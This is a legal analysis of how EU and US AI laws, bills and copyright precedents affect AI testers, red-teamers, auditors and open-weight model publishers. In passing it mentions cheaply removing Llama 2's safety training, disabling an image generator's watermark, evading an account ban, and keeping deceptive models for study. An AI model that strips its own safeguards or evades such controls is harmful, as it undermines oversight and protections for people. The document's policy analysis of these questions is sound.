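| General-purpose models | Since August 2025, with until August 2027 for models already on the market | Partly, unless the model has systemic risk |
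| Transparency under Article 50 | Since August 2026, with until December 2, 2026 for older generators to mark their output | No |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing | From December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2, 2028 | No |

The new Article 4a could help people who test for bias. It lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. To rely on it, a tester would have to claim to be a deployer. The tester also could not let other parties receive the data, which rules out typing it into a company's chatbot. Article 4a therefore suits researchers who run a model on their own computers.

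Researchers who rely on Article 2(6) may not be able to use the Act's permission to process personal data, because that exemption takes a system out of the whole Act. They would have to find permission in data protection law, which has its own rules for research.

### Claims under other laws

The exemptions remove only duties under the AI Act. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, and Article 2(7) preserves data protection law, so a tester who extracts strangers' phone numbers from a chatbot must still handle them lawfully. According to the Omnibus recitals, the new image bans also do not prevent prosecution under other criminal laws or stop victims from using national remedies.

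European hacking law raises similar questions to the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally access an information system without right by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the system's owner nor national law permits it. A banned tester who opens a second account could argue that using a valid password does not infringe a security measure, but Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act would not support that argument. Some European countries protect security researchers from hacking charges, but through their own laws.

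Contract claims also depend on national law, and a company can still close a researcher's account. Copyright law offers a little more protection. Under the EU's 2009 software directive, a person with the right to use a copy of a program may study and test how it works while running it, and a contract cannot remove this right. That could help a researcher who has downloaded an AI program, though whether a model's weights count as a program is uncertain. It hardly helps someone who uses a chatbot on the company's servers and never receives a copy.

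The Commission's AI Office, which supervises many of the largest chatbots, can put a few outsiders in a much stronger position. Under the Omnibus, it can appoint independent experts to assist it and order a company to provide access to its AI system, both without the company's consent. But the AI Office chooses the experts, and an access order would not give the banned tester an account.

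## Open-source developers under American AI bills

A safe harbor that requires monitoring users or answering takedown notices may suit a company that runs a chatbot but be impossible for an open-source developer to use. The company can close an account, add a filter or switch the model off, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this to copies other people have downloaded. It doesn't know who has them, can't see what they produce and can't delete images made with them. Disclosure conditions like the RISE Act's are easier for open-source developers to meet.

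Unlike EU law, American bills seldom give developers lighter duties for using an open-source license. They protect open-source developers mostly through size thresholds and narrow definitions of what is forbidden.

### Whose size a threshold measures

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which is high enough to leave out most small developers. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the biggest open-weight models of 2024, would have fallen below it, since Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to show good faith or prove that its license is open enough.

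This works less well if the threshold measures the model instead of the person. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that has not become law, would require developers of advanced systems to join a federal testing program. Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai* describes the bill's threshold, also 10²⁶ operations, as deliberately high. But according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill treats releasing an open-source system as deploying it, and it covers people who "substantially modify" an advanced system. A three-person company that adapts a downloaded frontier model might have to join the program because of computing that somebody else paid for.

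A threshold exempts small developers only from the duties it is attached to. Senator Marsha Blackburn's unnumbered 2026 draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, defines a "covered entity" by thresholds such as $500 million in annual revenue. But its duty of care for chatbots applies to "each developer", not just covered entities. A volunteer who gives away a chat program would have to take reasonable care in its "design, development, and operation", even though other people operate the copies. The volunteer might avoid this duty by publishing only the weights, because the draft defines a chatbot as a service or a software application.

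### SB 1047 and responsibility for other people's copies

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how a bill with a high threshold can still trouble open-source developers. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or similar disasters.

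Critics read early drafts as requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which would have ruled out publishing the weights. Legislators limited the duty to copies the developer controls. A developer that published its weights could then comply by switching off its own servers, regardless of what others did with the copies they downloaded.

Amendments to California's SB 1047 in August 2024 made people who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This protected almost every startup and hobbyist, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care that their modified copies would not cause a catastrophe. Modifying a copy can be very cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

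Other amendments softened that responsibility. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. A publisher could have argued that it had tested how easily people could undo its safeguards and found the remaining risk acceptable. But if its tests showed that a cheaply altered copy could help somebody build a biological weapon, it would probably have had to keep the weights private, which supporters saw as a reason to pass the bill. The amendments therefore reassured people who adapt models more than the few companies able to publish the largest ones.

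Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. His veto spared open-weight publishers from the bill, but a law based on his objection could cover far more of them.

SB 53 has no shutdown duty and does not hold developers responsible for other people's copies of their models. The safety plan it requires must cover the security of *unreleased* weights, so publishing weights does not breach that requirement. SB 53 adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's open frontier model might count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the model, but it would be too small for the law's main penalties.

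### The NO FAKES Act's liability for tools

Some bills regulate tools by their purpose, regardless of size. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give people a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, this is the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, as the law firm CMS reported, and sent an amended text to the full Senate six days later. BillTrack50 lists no action on the House version since its referral to committee in May. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

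Anyone who makes an unauthorized replica available to the public would be liable, and so would some people who distribute tools for making them. A tool is covered if its maker "primarily designed" it to produce unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", if it has little other commercial use, or if somebody markets it for that purpose. The test closely follows section 1201's ban on tools for breaking digital locks, but the words "specifically identified" make it much narrower.

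Those words protect general-purpose models, and probably also a program that can copy any voice from a short recording, since its maker has no particular person in mind. A singer's lawyer could argue that the user identifies a person each time. The maker has the better argument, because the bill has a separate safe harbor for products merely "capable of producing digital replicas". But a developer could lose this protection through marketing alone, for example with a demonstration page that invites visitors to imitate a famous actor.

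The safe harbor for products is the clause that matters most to publishers of open weights. If a product does not meet the bill's test for a forbidden tool, its distributor is not liable, "directly or secondarily", for replicas that other people make with it. The publisher doesn't have to monitor users, recall copies or answer notices. The table covers four people who handle the same voice model in turn.

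| Person | Action | Likely position if the bill passed |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Publishes a general voice model | Not liable for what others make with it |
| Hobbyist | Fine-tunes the model to imitate a named singer and uploads the result | Liable for at least $5,000 for the model |
| Code host | Stores the hobbyist's model for anyone to download | Not liable if it meets the conditions and removes the model after a valid notice |
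| Musician | Releases a song in the cloned voice | Liable for at least $5,000 for the song |

The singer could recover more by proving larger losses, and a record company with an exclusive contract could sue too. Labeling the voice as artificial would be no defense.

The volunteer's protection is strong but adds little, because it mainly removes liability that the same bill would create. It applies only to claims "under this section", and the bill preserves claims against toolmakers under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. One such law, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, covers software whose primary purpose is producing somebody's voice or likeness without permission. A publisher of such software could defeat a federal claim and still be liable under Tennessee law.

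### Takedown notices for models

A website with user uploads can avoid liability under the NO FAKES Act by removing unauthorized material after a valid notice. It is unclear which rules would apply to a code host such as GitHub or Hugging Face. The strictest rules are for sites that mainly offer "user uploaded material", which the bill defines as videos, images, audio files and "other similar material". Model weights may not fit this definition. If they don't, a host could still choose to join the notice system by registering an agent with the Copyright Office and adopting a policy for banning repeat violators.

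A host's duties under the bill would be lighter for models than for songs or videos. After a notice about a fake song, a video-sharing site would have to remove that song and any matching copies that users upload later. This matching duty covers works containing replicas but not tools. A code host would have to remove the model identified in a notice, but it apparently wouldn't have to search for the same weights under another name.

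A simpler protection covers people and organizations outside the notice system, who avoid liability if they remove the material as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible" after learning of the violation. This suits a developer who posts a model on a personal website, because it requires no registration and only feasible steps. The developer can delete the file but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded, and a court would have little reason to require that. However, somebody who set out to clone a singer's voice knew about the violation from the start, so removing the material only after a complaint would probably be too late.

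Developers would find it harder to contest a mistaken notice. To do so, they must provide a signature witnessed in person by a notary, contact details, and consent to be sued in federal court. The host may then restore the model after at least 14 days, but doesn't have to. A rights holder can also get a subpoena for the uploader's identity from a court clerk without persuading a judge that the claim is sound. Many open-source developers work under pseudonyms, and some would abandon a lawful model rather than give up their anonymity. Rights holders who knowingly send a false notice, or fail to consider the exceptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000, which should deter careless notices.

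### Who counts as a researcher

*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, says the 2026 version exempts "libraries, archives, and research institutions". The bill exempts qualifying nonprofit libraries and archives, and any "accredited nonprofit educational institution" acting without a commercial purpose. It also covers employees of these institutions while they do their jobs. A nonprofit laboratory that studies deepfakes but teaches no students would not qualify, even though it is a research institution in the ordinary sense. A doctoral student who is not employed by the university might not qualify either.

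Most people who test voice models would not need the exemption, because the bill punishes releasing replicas or forbidden tools to the public. A tester who checks whether a model will imitate a senator and keeps the recording private does not violate the bill. The gap in the exemption matters to independent researchers who publish collections of fakes for training detectors. They would have to rely on the exception for commentary, criticism and scholarship, which is open to everyone but requires a use "consistent with the public interest" and does not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

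### The COPIED Act and provenance data

The COPIED Act deals with provenance data, information attached to a file that records where the file came from or whether AI made it. Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as S. 1396. It does not appear to have passed either chamber, and Blackburn's draft has a title on the same subject.

The bill forbids anyone to knowingly remove, alter or disable provenance data to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms may not tamper with the data for any purpose. A website or app is a large platform if it has at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users.

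Only these platforms can use the bill's exception for security research, and the research must aim to improve the platform's own security. The exception doesn't cover an academic who strips watermarks from images to see how easily they come off. But the academic doesn't need it, because the general ban doesn't apply to someone who isn't deceiving anyone. The exception qualifies only the stricter rule for platforms, so it is weak support for an argument that Congress meant to forbid everyone else's research.

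People who publish watermark-removal software are also better off under the COPIED Act than under section 1201. The Act bans removing the data but doesn't separately ban supplying tools to remove it, although the Federal Trade Commission might argue that a supplier had helped somebody deceive.

The bill would require anyone who commercially supplies a tool made mainly for creating synthetic content, such as an image generator, to let users attach provenance data and to take reasonable measures to make that data hard to remove. A company can enforce this when the model runs on its own servers, but users of an open model can edit the code that adds the label. Users of the original Stable Diffusion could turn off its watermark by deleting a single line. The bill requires security measures only where they are technically feasible, which gives publishers a reasonable defense, and the duty doesn't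 cover volunteers with no commercial purpose.

The bill's rule on training data could affect both kinds of publisher. It forbids using content that carries provenance data to train an AI system for a commercial purpose without the owner's consent. The rule has no size threshold, so a two-person company that gives away its weights to attract paying customers could be liable.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

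Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment.

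The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no exception for safety research or open models. An exception would matter because the bill reaches well beyond superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and, according to Roll Call, the capacities to deceive humans and to help design weapons of mass destruction.

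The ban on possession is the greatest danger to users of open weights. Many models small enough to run on a laptop can deceive people, so on a literal reading anyone who had downloaded one could be breaking the law, including a safety researcher who keeps a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level abilities. Outsiders can modify open weights far more easily than a model on a company's servers, so a model that is lawful while closed could become illegal if its weights were released.

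These uncertainties matter because the penalties would be severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty". Reason notes that reckless violations count as well as intentional ones. A publisher who releases weights knowing that people may build a banned system from them could be accused of recklessness.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and prosecutors would be unlikely to pursue a student with a laptop. Some safety researchers support the bill despite its breadth. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*, Cappelletti (2026) quoted an OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus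 (2026) saw arguments for a temporary pause but opposed the bill because he thought it went too far.

The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress and will lapse in early January. But Casar wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. If its drafters again ban possession, they will need to decide whether researchers may keep such systems for study, and whether people must delete models they downloaded lawfully.

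### The case for reaching toolmakers

Rights holders and child-safety groups want laws to cover toolmakers because removing fakes one at a time is slow and new ones keep appearing. A record company can get a fake song taken down, but anyone with the voice model can make another in minutes. In 2023 the Recording Industry Association of America complained to the U.S. Trade Representative about Voicify, a website that offered AI models of famous singers' voices. The association's chief executive, Mitch Glazier, praised the NO FAKES Act for offering protection "while securing freedom of expression", according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026).

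The argument is more urgent for images of child abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline, where no company could detect them. Only the people who made, altered or hosted the model have a chance to prevent this. A law that punishes only the people who make or share the images takes effect after the harm is done. The DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026 according to Steptoe, has that limit because it lets victims of sexually explicit fakes sue the people who produce or distribute the fakes.

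Open-source advocates reply that developers cannot foresee every use of a general tool, and that liability for other people's conduct would stop them from publishing. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this objection to the AI LEAD Act, which would hold developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous AI. Barkley told Reason magazine that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, exists because researchers could release imperfect models openly and improve them.

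That objection is strong against strict liability, under which even a careful publisher could have to pay, but it has little force against a ban on tools built for abuse. Somebody who trains a model on photographs of one child, or on one singer's recordings, knows what the model is for. The NO FAKES Act makes roughly this distinction, as does the British ban on image-generators, with some protection for hosts that do not know what they are storing. The hard cases are general image models whose developers have good reason to expect abuse. A narrow definition lets these developers publish a model without cleaning its training data or testing it. Legislators could require those precautions before release, while the developer still controls the model, without making the developer liable for every later copy. But developers could not safely test whether a model produces child abuse images until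 the law let them create such images in a test.

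## Savings clauses in copyright law and federal preemption bills

A savings clause can preserve a right and still leave its holder worse off. A researcher who keeps every defense to an old claim can lose to a new claim that those defenses don't cover, as happened with fair use under section 1201. In bills that would let federal law override state AI laws, a savings clause can also favor companies if it preserves the general state laws they use against testers but not the AI-specific ones that protect testers.

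### Fair use after section 1201

Section 1201(c)(1) preserves the defenses to copyright infringement, "including fair use, under this title". Suppose a researcher decrypts an AI model stored on a phone to test it for bias. Copying the model for the tests may well be fair use, so an infringement claim would probably fail. But the company can also sue over the decryption itself. That claim would be for circumvention, which is a separate wrong, and the clause mentions only defenses to infringement.

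The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, read the clause this way in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal in the *Reimerdes* case about DVD decryption. Eric Corley, the hacker magazine's publisher, argued that the clause must let people break a lock to make fair use of the film behind it. The judges held that section 1201 concerns the "digital walls guarding copyrighted material", while ordinary copyright law governs what people do with the material afterwards. They added that fair use had never guaranteed access by a person's preferred method, and that a critic who wanted to show part of a film could point a camcorder at the screen.

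The phone's owner could similarly test the model through its app instead of decrypting it. That might reveal biased answers but would reveal much less about their causes.

Corley also relied on section 1201(c)(4), under which nothing in the section shall "enlarge or diminish" free speech rights in the use of computers and other electronics. The judges gave it almost no weight, because Congress cannot diminish constitutional rights by statute anyway.

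### Where the appeals courts disagree

The Federal Circuit gave section 1201(c)(1) more force in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage door openers with software that changed the signal after each use. Skylink sold a universal remote that bypassed this software, and Chamberlain sued it for supplying a circumvention tool. The court ruled for Skylink because homeowners who open their own garage doors do not infringe anyone's copyright. It held that a company must prove a link between the circumvention and infringement, partly because otherwise companies could use digital locks to abolish fair use for their products.

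The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded Blizzard's software for detecting such programs. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. MDY still lost part of the case because selling Glider violated section 1201. The section's ban on tools for defeating access controls protects "a work", while its ban on tools for defeating copy controls protects "a right of a copyright owner". The court concluded from this difference that only the second ban required a connection to infringement.

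The disagreement matters to the researcher with the phone because the company would have to show that the decryption was connected to infringement under *Chamberlain* but not under *MDY*. Showing that connection would be difficult if the copying was fair use. California is in the Ninth Circuit, so *MDY* governs suits that AI companies bring there. *Chamberlain* has a narrow reach because the Federal Circuit hears few copyright cases and follows the regional circuit's law when it does.

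Neither court decided whether fair use can itself be a defense to circumvention. A researcher in California could still raise that defense, but would be asking a judge to recognize a defense that the savings clause does not provide.

In *Green v. Department of Justice*, Matthew Green, a computer security professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer who wanted to sell a device for editing high-definition video, made the broader argument that section 1201 violates the First Amendment because it stops people from making fair use of works. The federal appeals court in Washington refused Huang a preliminary injunction in 2022, reasoning that the law restricts what computer code does, regardless of any message it carries. In 2024 the court rejected the claim that section 1201 is unconstitutional on its face, because the law has many legitimate applications, such as stopping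 piracy, and the challengers had not shown that the unconstitutional ones outweighed them. An individual researcher can still argue that the law is unconstitutional in a particular case, but will probably have to be sued or credibly threatened first.

### The savings clause that protected libraries

Another copyright savings clause worked much better. Several universities let Google scan their library books and pooled the copies in HathiTrust, a digital library of more than ten million works. Users could search for a word and see which pages contained it, but not the text. People whose disabilities kept them from reading print could get whole books.

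The Authors Guild sued the libraries for infringement. Section 108 of the Copyright Act lets libraries make certain copies, such as up to three to replace a damaged book if they cannot buy another at a fair price. Scanning millions of books plainly went beyond what that section allows. The Guild argued by negative implication that Congress, in listing the copies libraries may make, had left no room for fair use.

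In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit rejected the argument that section 108 prevents libraries from relying on fair use, because section 108(f)(4) provides that nothing in the section "in any way affects the right of fair use". The court then held that the search engine and the copies for people with disabilities were both fair use.

The two clauses have similar wording, but the one for libraries is somewhat broader because it saves a "right" of fair use instead of listing fair use among the defenses to infringement. Corley could have made a stronger argument from that wording, namely that a ban on breaking a lock affects the right to use what is behind it. But he would still have had to overcome the judges' view that fair use does not guarantee access.

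The larger difference was in the plaintiffs' claims. The Authors Guild sued the libraries for infringement. Fair use was already a defense to infringement, so the libraries only needed the clause to preserve it. Corley faced a claim that had not existed before 1998, and a clause that left the old defenses unchanged gave him no defense to the new claim.

Congress could have extended fair use to the new claim. The Digital Media Consumers' Rights Act, a 2003 bill from Representative Rick Boucher that never passed, would have amended section 1201(c)(1) so that circumvention violated the section only if it resulted in infringement. This would have protected the researcher with the phone as long as the copying was fair use.

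The libraries' clause also preserves any contractual obligations a library accepted when it obtained a work. A publisher can therefore still sue over copying that its contract forbids, even if the copying is fair use.

### How a saved lawsuit can still fail

Savings clauses in preemption laws preserve state law. Congress can displace state law expressly, by listing what states may not do. Courts also set aside state rules that conflict with federal law, even if no federal statute mentions those rules. A savings clause may protect a state rule from the express ban but not from being set aside for such a conflict.

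In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier sued Honda for negligent design after she was hurt crashing a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no driver's airbag. The federal vehicle safety law barred states from setting their own standards where a federal one existed, but its savings clause provided that meeting the federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

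The Supreme Court agreed that this clause kept her suit out of the express ban, but ruled against her five to four because the suit conflicted with federal policy. The majority wrote that the savings clause "does *not* bar the ordinary working of conflict pre-emption principles." The Department of Transportation had phased in airbags and automatic seat belts, requiring them in only some 1987 cars, so that manufacturers could try different devices and the public could get used to them. A jury verdict that every car needed an airbag would have undone that choice.

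The Court limited this reasoning in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. The Court let the family of a woman who died wearing a lap belt sue, because regulators had no strong policy reason for keeping that choice open. A company relying on *Geier* therefore needs to show that regulators wanted it to have the choice, not merely that they allowed it.

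### What the Great American AI Act would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of their Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They invited comments before formally introducing the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026), but they do not appear to have introduced it.

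The draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. As quoted in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, the draft defines a model as a "set of parameter values or weights". Development covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and evaluating whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

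The draft expressly preserves general laws, common law remedies, and state laws on activities at or after deployment. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives examples of subjects on which state law would survive, including product liability, copyright, privacy and child sexual abuse material. It also says that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with similar national rules.

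California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office says the draft would preempt that law and require transparency reports only from frontier developers. This would spare some open-source developers, such as volunteers, from writing the summaries, but people who study training data would lose a source of information. Publishing weights would count as deployment because it makes them available for copying, so state laws on distributing harmful tools, such as Tennessee's law on voice cloning, would probably still apply to open-weight publishers.

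The draft is much narrower than the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 to 1 in July 2025. That proposal covered AI systems as well as models, and the use of AI as well as its development, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

Lawyers disagree about how much narrower it is. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to look at a state law's effects as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. California had presented the ban as a rule about sales, but the Court treated it as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. On this approach, the draft would also displace a chatbot law that companies could realistically satisfy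 only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" displace Colorado's new law on automated decisions and Texas's AI law.

*A Missing Word* replies that Bullock has overlooked the word "model". Most state laws regulate chatbots, hiring tools and other systems built around models, and companies can usually comply by changing instructions, filters or account settings without retraining the model. The Texas law does not allow civil penalties for a system that nobody has deployed.

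The definitions support this reply for most of the laws that Bullock lists. His argument is stronger for a rule that leaves a company no practical way to comply except by retraining. Even then, the word "specifically" suggests that Congress was aiming at laws about model development itself, and the law in the meat case had no such word. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that core safety work takes place during development. That is a good reason to oppose the division, but it doesn't show that courts would draw the line more broadly than the text does.

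*Geier* is a separate reason to doubt that the common law claims saved by the draft would survive preemption. Suppose a hospital sues a developer for carelessly training a model that attacked its network. The developer could argue that it had followed a safety plan approved by a federally licensed auditor, and that a jury should not second-guess the federal system. Under the current draft, this argument is weaker than Honda's, because developers would write their own plans and no regulator would have chosen a mix of safety methods that a verdict could upset. But the draft would let the Secretary of Commerce write detailed rules. If those rules deliberately left developers a choice, the argument would be stronger, despite the savings clause.

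Preemption could also survive without the federal duties offered in exchange for it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* (2026) notes that the draft does not specify what happens if courts strike down one part of it. Courts usually leave the rest in force. If AI companies persuaded a court that the disclosure duties violate the First Amendment, the court could strike down those duties but keep the ban on state laws. Outside testers would then lose the information that state laws now require developers to publish and get nothing in return.

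### Whistleblowers, auditors and software maintainers

The draft's whistleblower section would help some people whom state laws leave out. It protects independent contractors as well as employees, at AI companies of any size, so it could cover a freelance red-teamer whom California's SB 53 leaves out. Workers could not waive these rights, even in an arbitration agreement. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double back pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

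But the worker is protected only when reporting a violation of federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers federal laws and regulations "related to the development, deployment, or operation of artificial intelligence". A warning about a dangerous but lawful training run would not qualify. Bullock calls this a serious defect and says Trahan's office has shown some willingness to fix it.

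The defect would matter more if the draft also displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules, which protect safety staff who warn the authorities about some dangers even when no law has been broken. Trahan's office includes whistleblower protection among the state standards that would become federal, which suggests that the sponsors expect the draft to displace those rules. California could argue that a rule against firing people regulates employment, not the development of a model. If that argument failed, some of the state's safety researchers would have less protection than they do now. New York's workers would keep their protection because the state's main whistleblower law isn't specific to AI.

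The whistleblower section does not expire, but the transparency and audit sections expire after three years. Unless Congress renewed them, employees would keep their protection but have fewer federal AI rules whose violation they could report.

The draft gives auditors the clearest immunity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license "independent verification organizations", and each large frontier developer would have to hire one to audit it every six months. FPF says developers would have to give these auditors timely access to unredacted materials, but could set reasonable limits to protect trade secrets. The auditors would have to report any limits on their work. These terms are firmer than those Apollo Research and Transluce negotiated with OpenAI, because the developer could not end the arrangement and go without an auditor.

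Obernolte's summary says that auditors would be "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". This immunity encourages auditors to take on work that might otherwise expose them to ruinous lawsuits, but people injured by a model that an auditor carelessly approved probably could not sue the auditor. They could still sue the developer, whose liability the draft preserves. Bullock observes that under Illinois law, only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit deters companies from hiring lenient auditors. The draft would keep that threat for developers and also let CAISI revoke a lenient auditor's license.

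A different section requires large frontier developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for cybersecurity purposes. A volunteer who maintains a widely used encryption program could use a restricted model to find flaws in that program. This helps maintainers because the developer could not refuse access, but the access is for securing their own software and does not give anyone a right to test the model. A maintainer who used it to look for racial bias in the model might break the developer's terms.

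None of these provisions protects the banned tester with a second account, because that tester does not work for the company, hold a federal license or maintain critical software.

### Whether the draft would favor companies over testers

The draft would not weaken any of the main claims against the tester. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a federal law, so a ban on state laws does not affect it. State computer crime laws, which apply to all computers, and common-law contract claims would survive even without the savings clause, because they do not "specifically" regulate AI models.

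A state law written to protect AI testers would not fall under the exception for general laws. If the draft preempted that law, testers would lose its protection, but the company could still bring legal claims against them. Whether the draft would preempt it depends on when the test takes place.

Suppose Oregon prohibited AI companies from suing or banning people who test chatbots in good faith. If the law covered only chatbots already available to the public, the draft would probably not preempt it, because the tests would take place after deployment and the draft preserves state laws on that period. Bullock's broader reading should not change the result, because a company could comply by changing its account rules without changing the model.

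If Oregon instead required companies to give outside testers access to their models before release, the draft would probably displace the law. The law would regulate how developers evaluate a model before deployment, and the draft's definition of development includes evaluation.

| State rule | Likely result under the House draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's contract claim against a tester | Survives | It comes from the common law |
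| Washington State's exclusion of "white hat" research from its hacking law | Survives | The hacking law covers all computers |
| A ban on suing or banning people who test released chatbots | Probably survives | The tests follow deployment |
| A duty to admit outside testers before release | Probably falls | It regulates evaluation before deployment |
| Arkansas's exception for testing in its law on child abuse material | Probably survives | It lifts a criminal ban without directing how anyone develops a model |

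If a court disagreed, the harshest result would come from striking down the Arkansas exception alone. The draft saves general laws against child sexual abuse material, so the crime would remain in force and the developer would lose its protection. A prosecutor would have to argue that federal law invalidated part of the state's own criminal code, which is unlikely, but a company's lawyers might still advise against the test.

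The text therefore supports the worry about unequal treatment mainly for pre-release tests. It would also prevent some future improvements, such as California's dropped proposal to make developers disclose outside evaluators' access before a release, which legislators could not revive for three years.

Broader preemption would put state laws that protect testers at greater risk. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the 2025 proposal spared state laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal impediments to AI or to facilitate its deployment or operation. A law protecting testers removes a legal impediment to research, but companies could argue that it makes deploying AI harder. The proposal also covered more than development, so the law would not have avoided preemption just because the testing took place after development.

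A model preemption statute by the policy writer Dean Ball lists "contract, and criminal law" among the general laws that states should keep. A company's contract and hacking claims fit easily within that list, but an AI-specific protection for testers would need a separate exception, or a narrow definition of what the statute displaces, to survive.

States can reduce the risk by protecting good-faith research on all online services instead of mentioning AI, but even this may not be completely safe. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock 2025) points out that nobody knows whether courts would treat a law as general if it does not mention AI but legislators passed it because of AI. Tennessee's voice-cloning law is the paper's example. States would have a stronger case that a research law is general if it covered AI chatbots, social media and online shops alike, particularly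 if legislators could point to research on sites that do not use AI.

### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026. According to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would impose a duty to design advanced AI with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

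Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold reported disputes over how far the bill should go. The negotiators had published no text by September 14 and appear not to have published any since, so we cannot tell whether their bill would displace only rules on model development or preserve state protections for researchers.

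In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators to set a federal minimum and let states go further. Under such a law, Oregon could protect people who test released chatbots and also require companies to admit outside testers before release. But a state law could still conflict with federal law in the way that defeated Geier's suit. If federal regulators deliberately limited pre-release testing to licensed auditors to keep dangerous models secure, a company could argue that Oregon's law undermined that choice.

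## Safe harbors that protect more, and the objections to them

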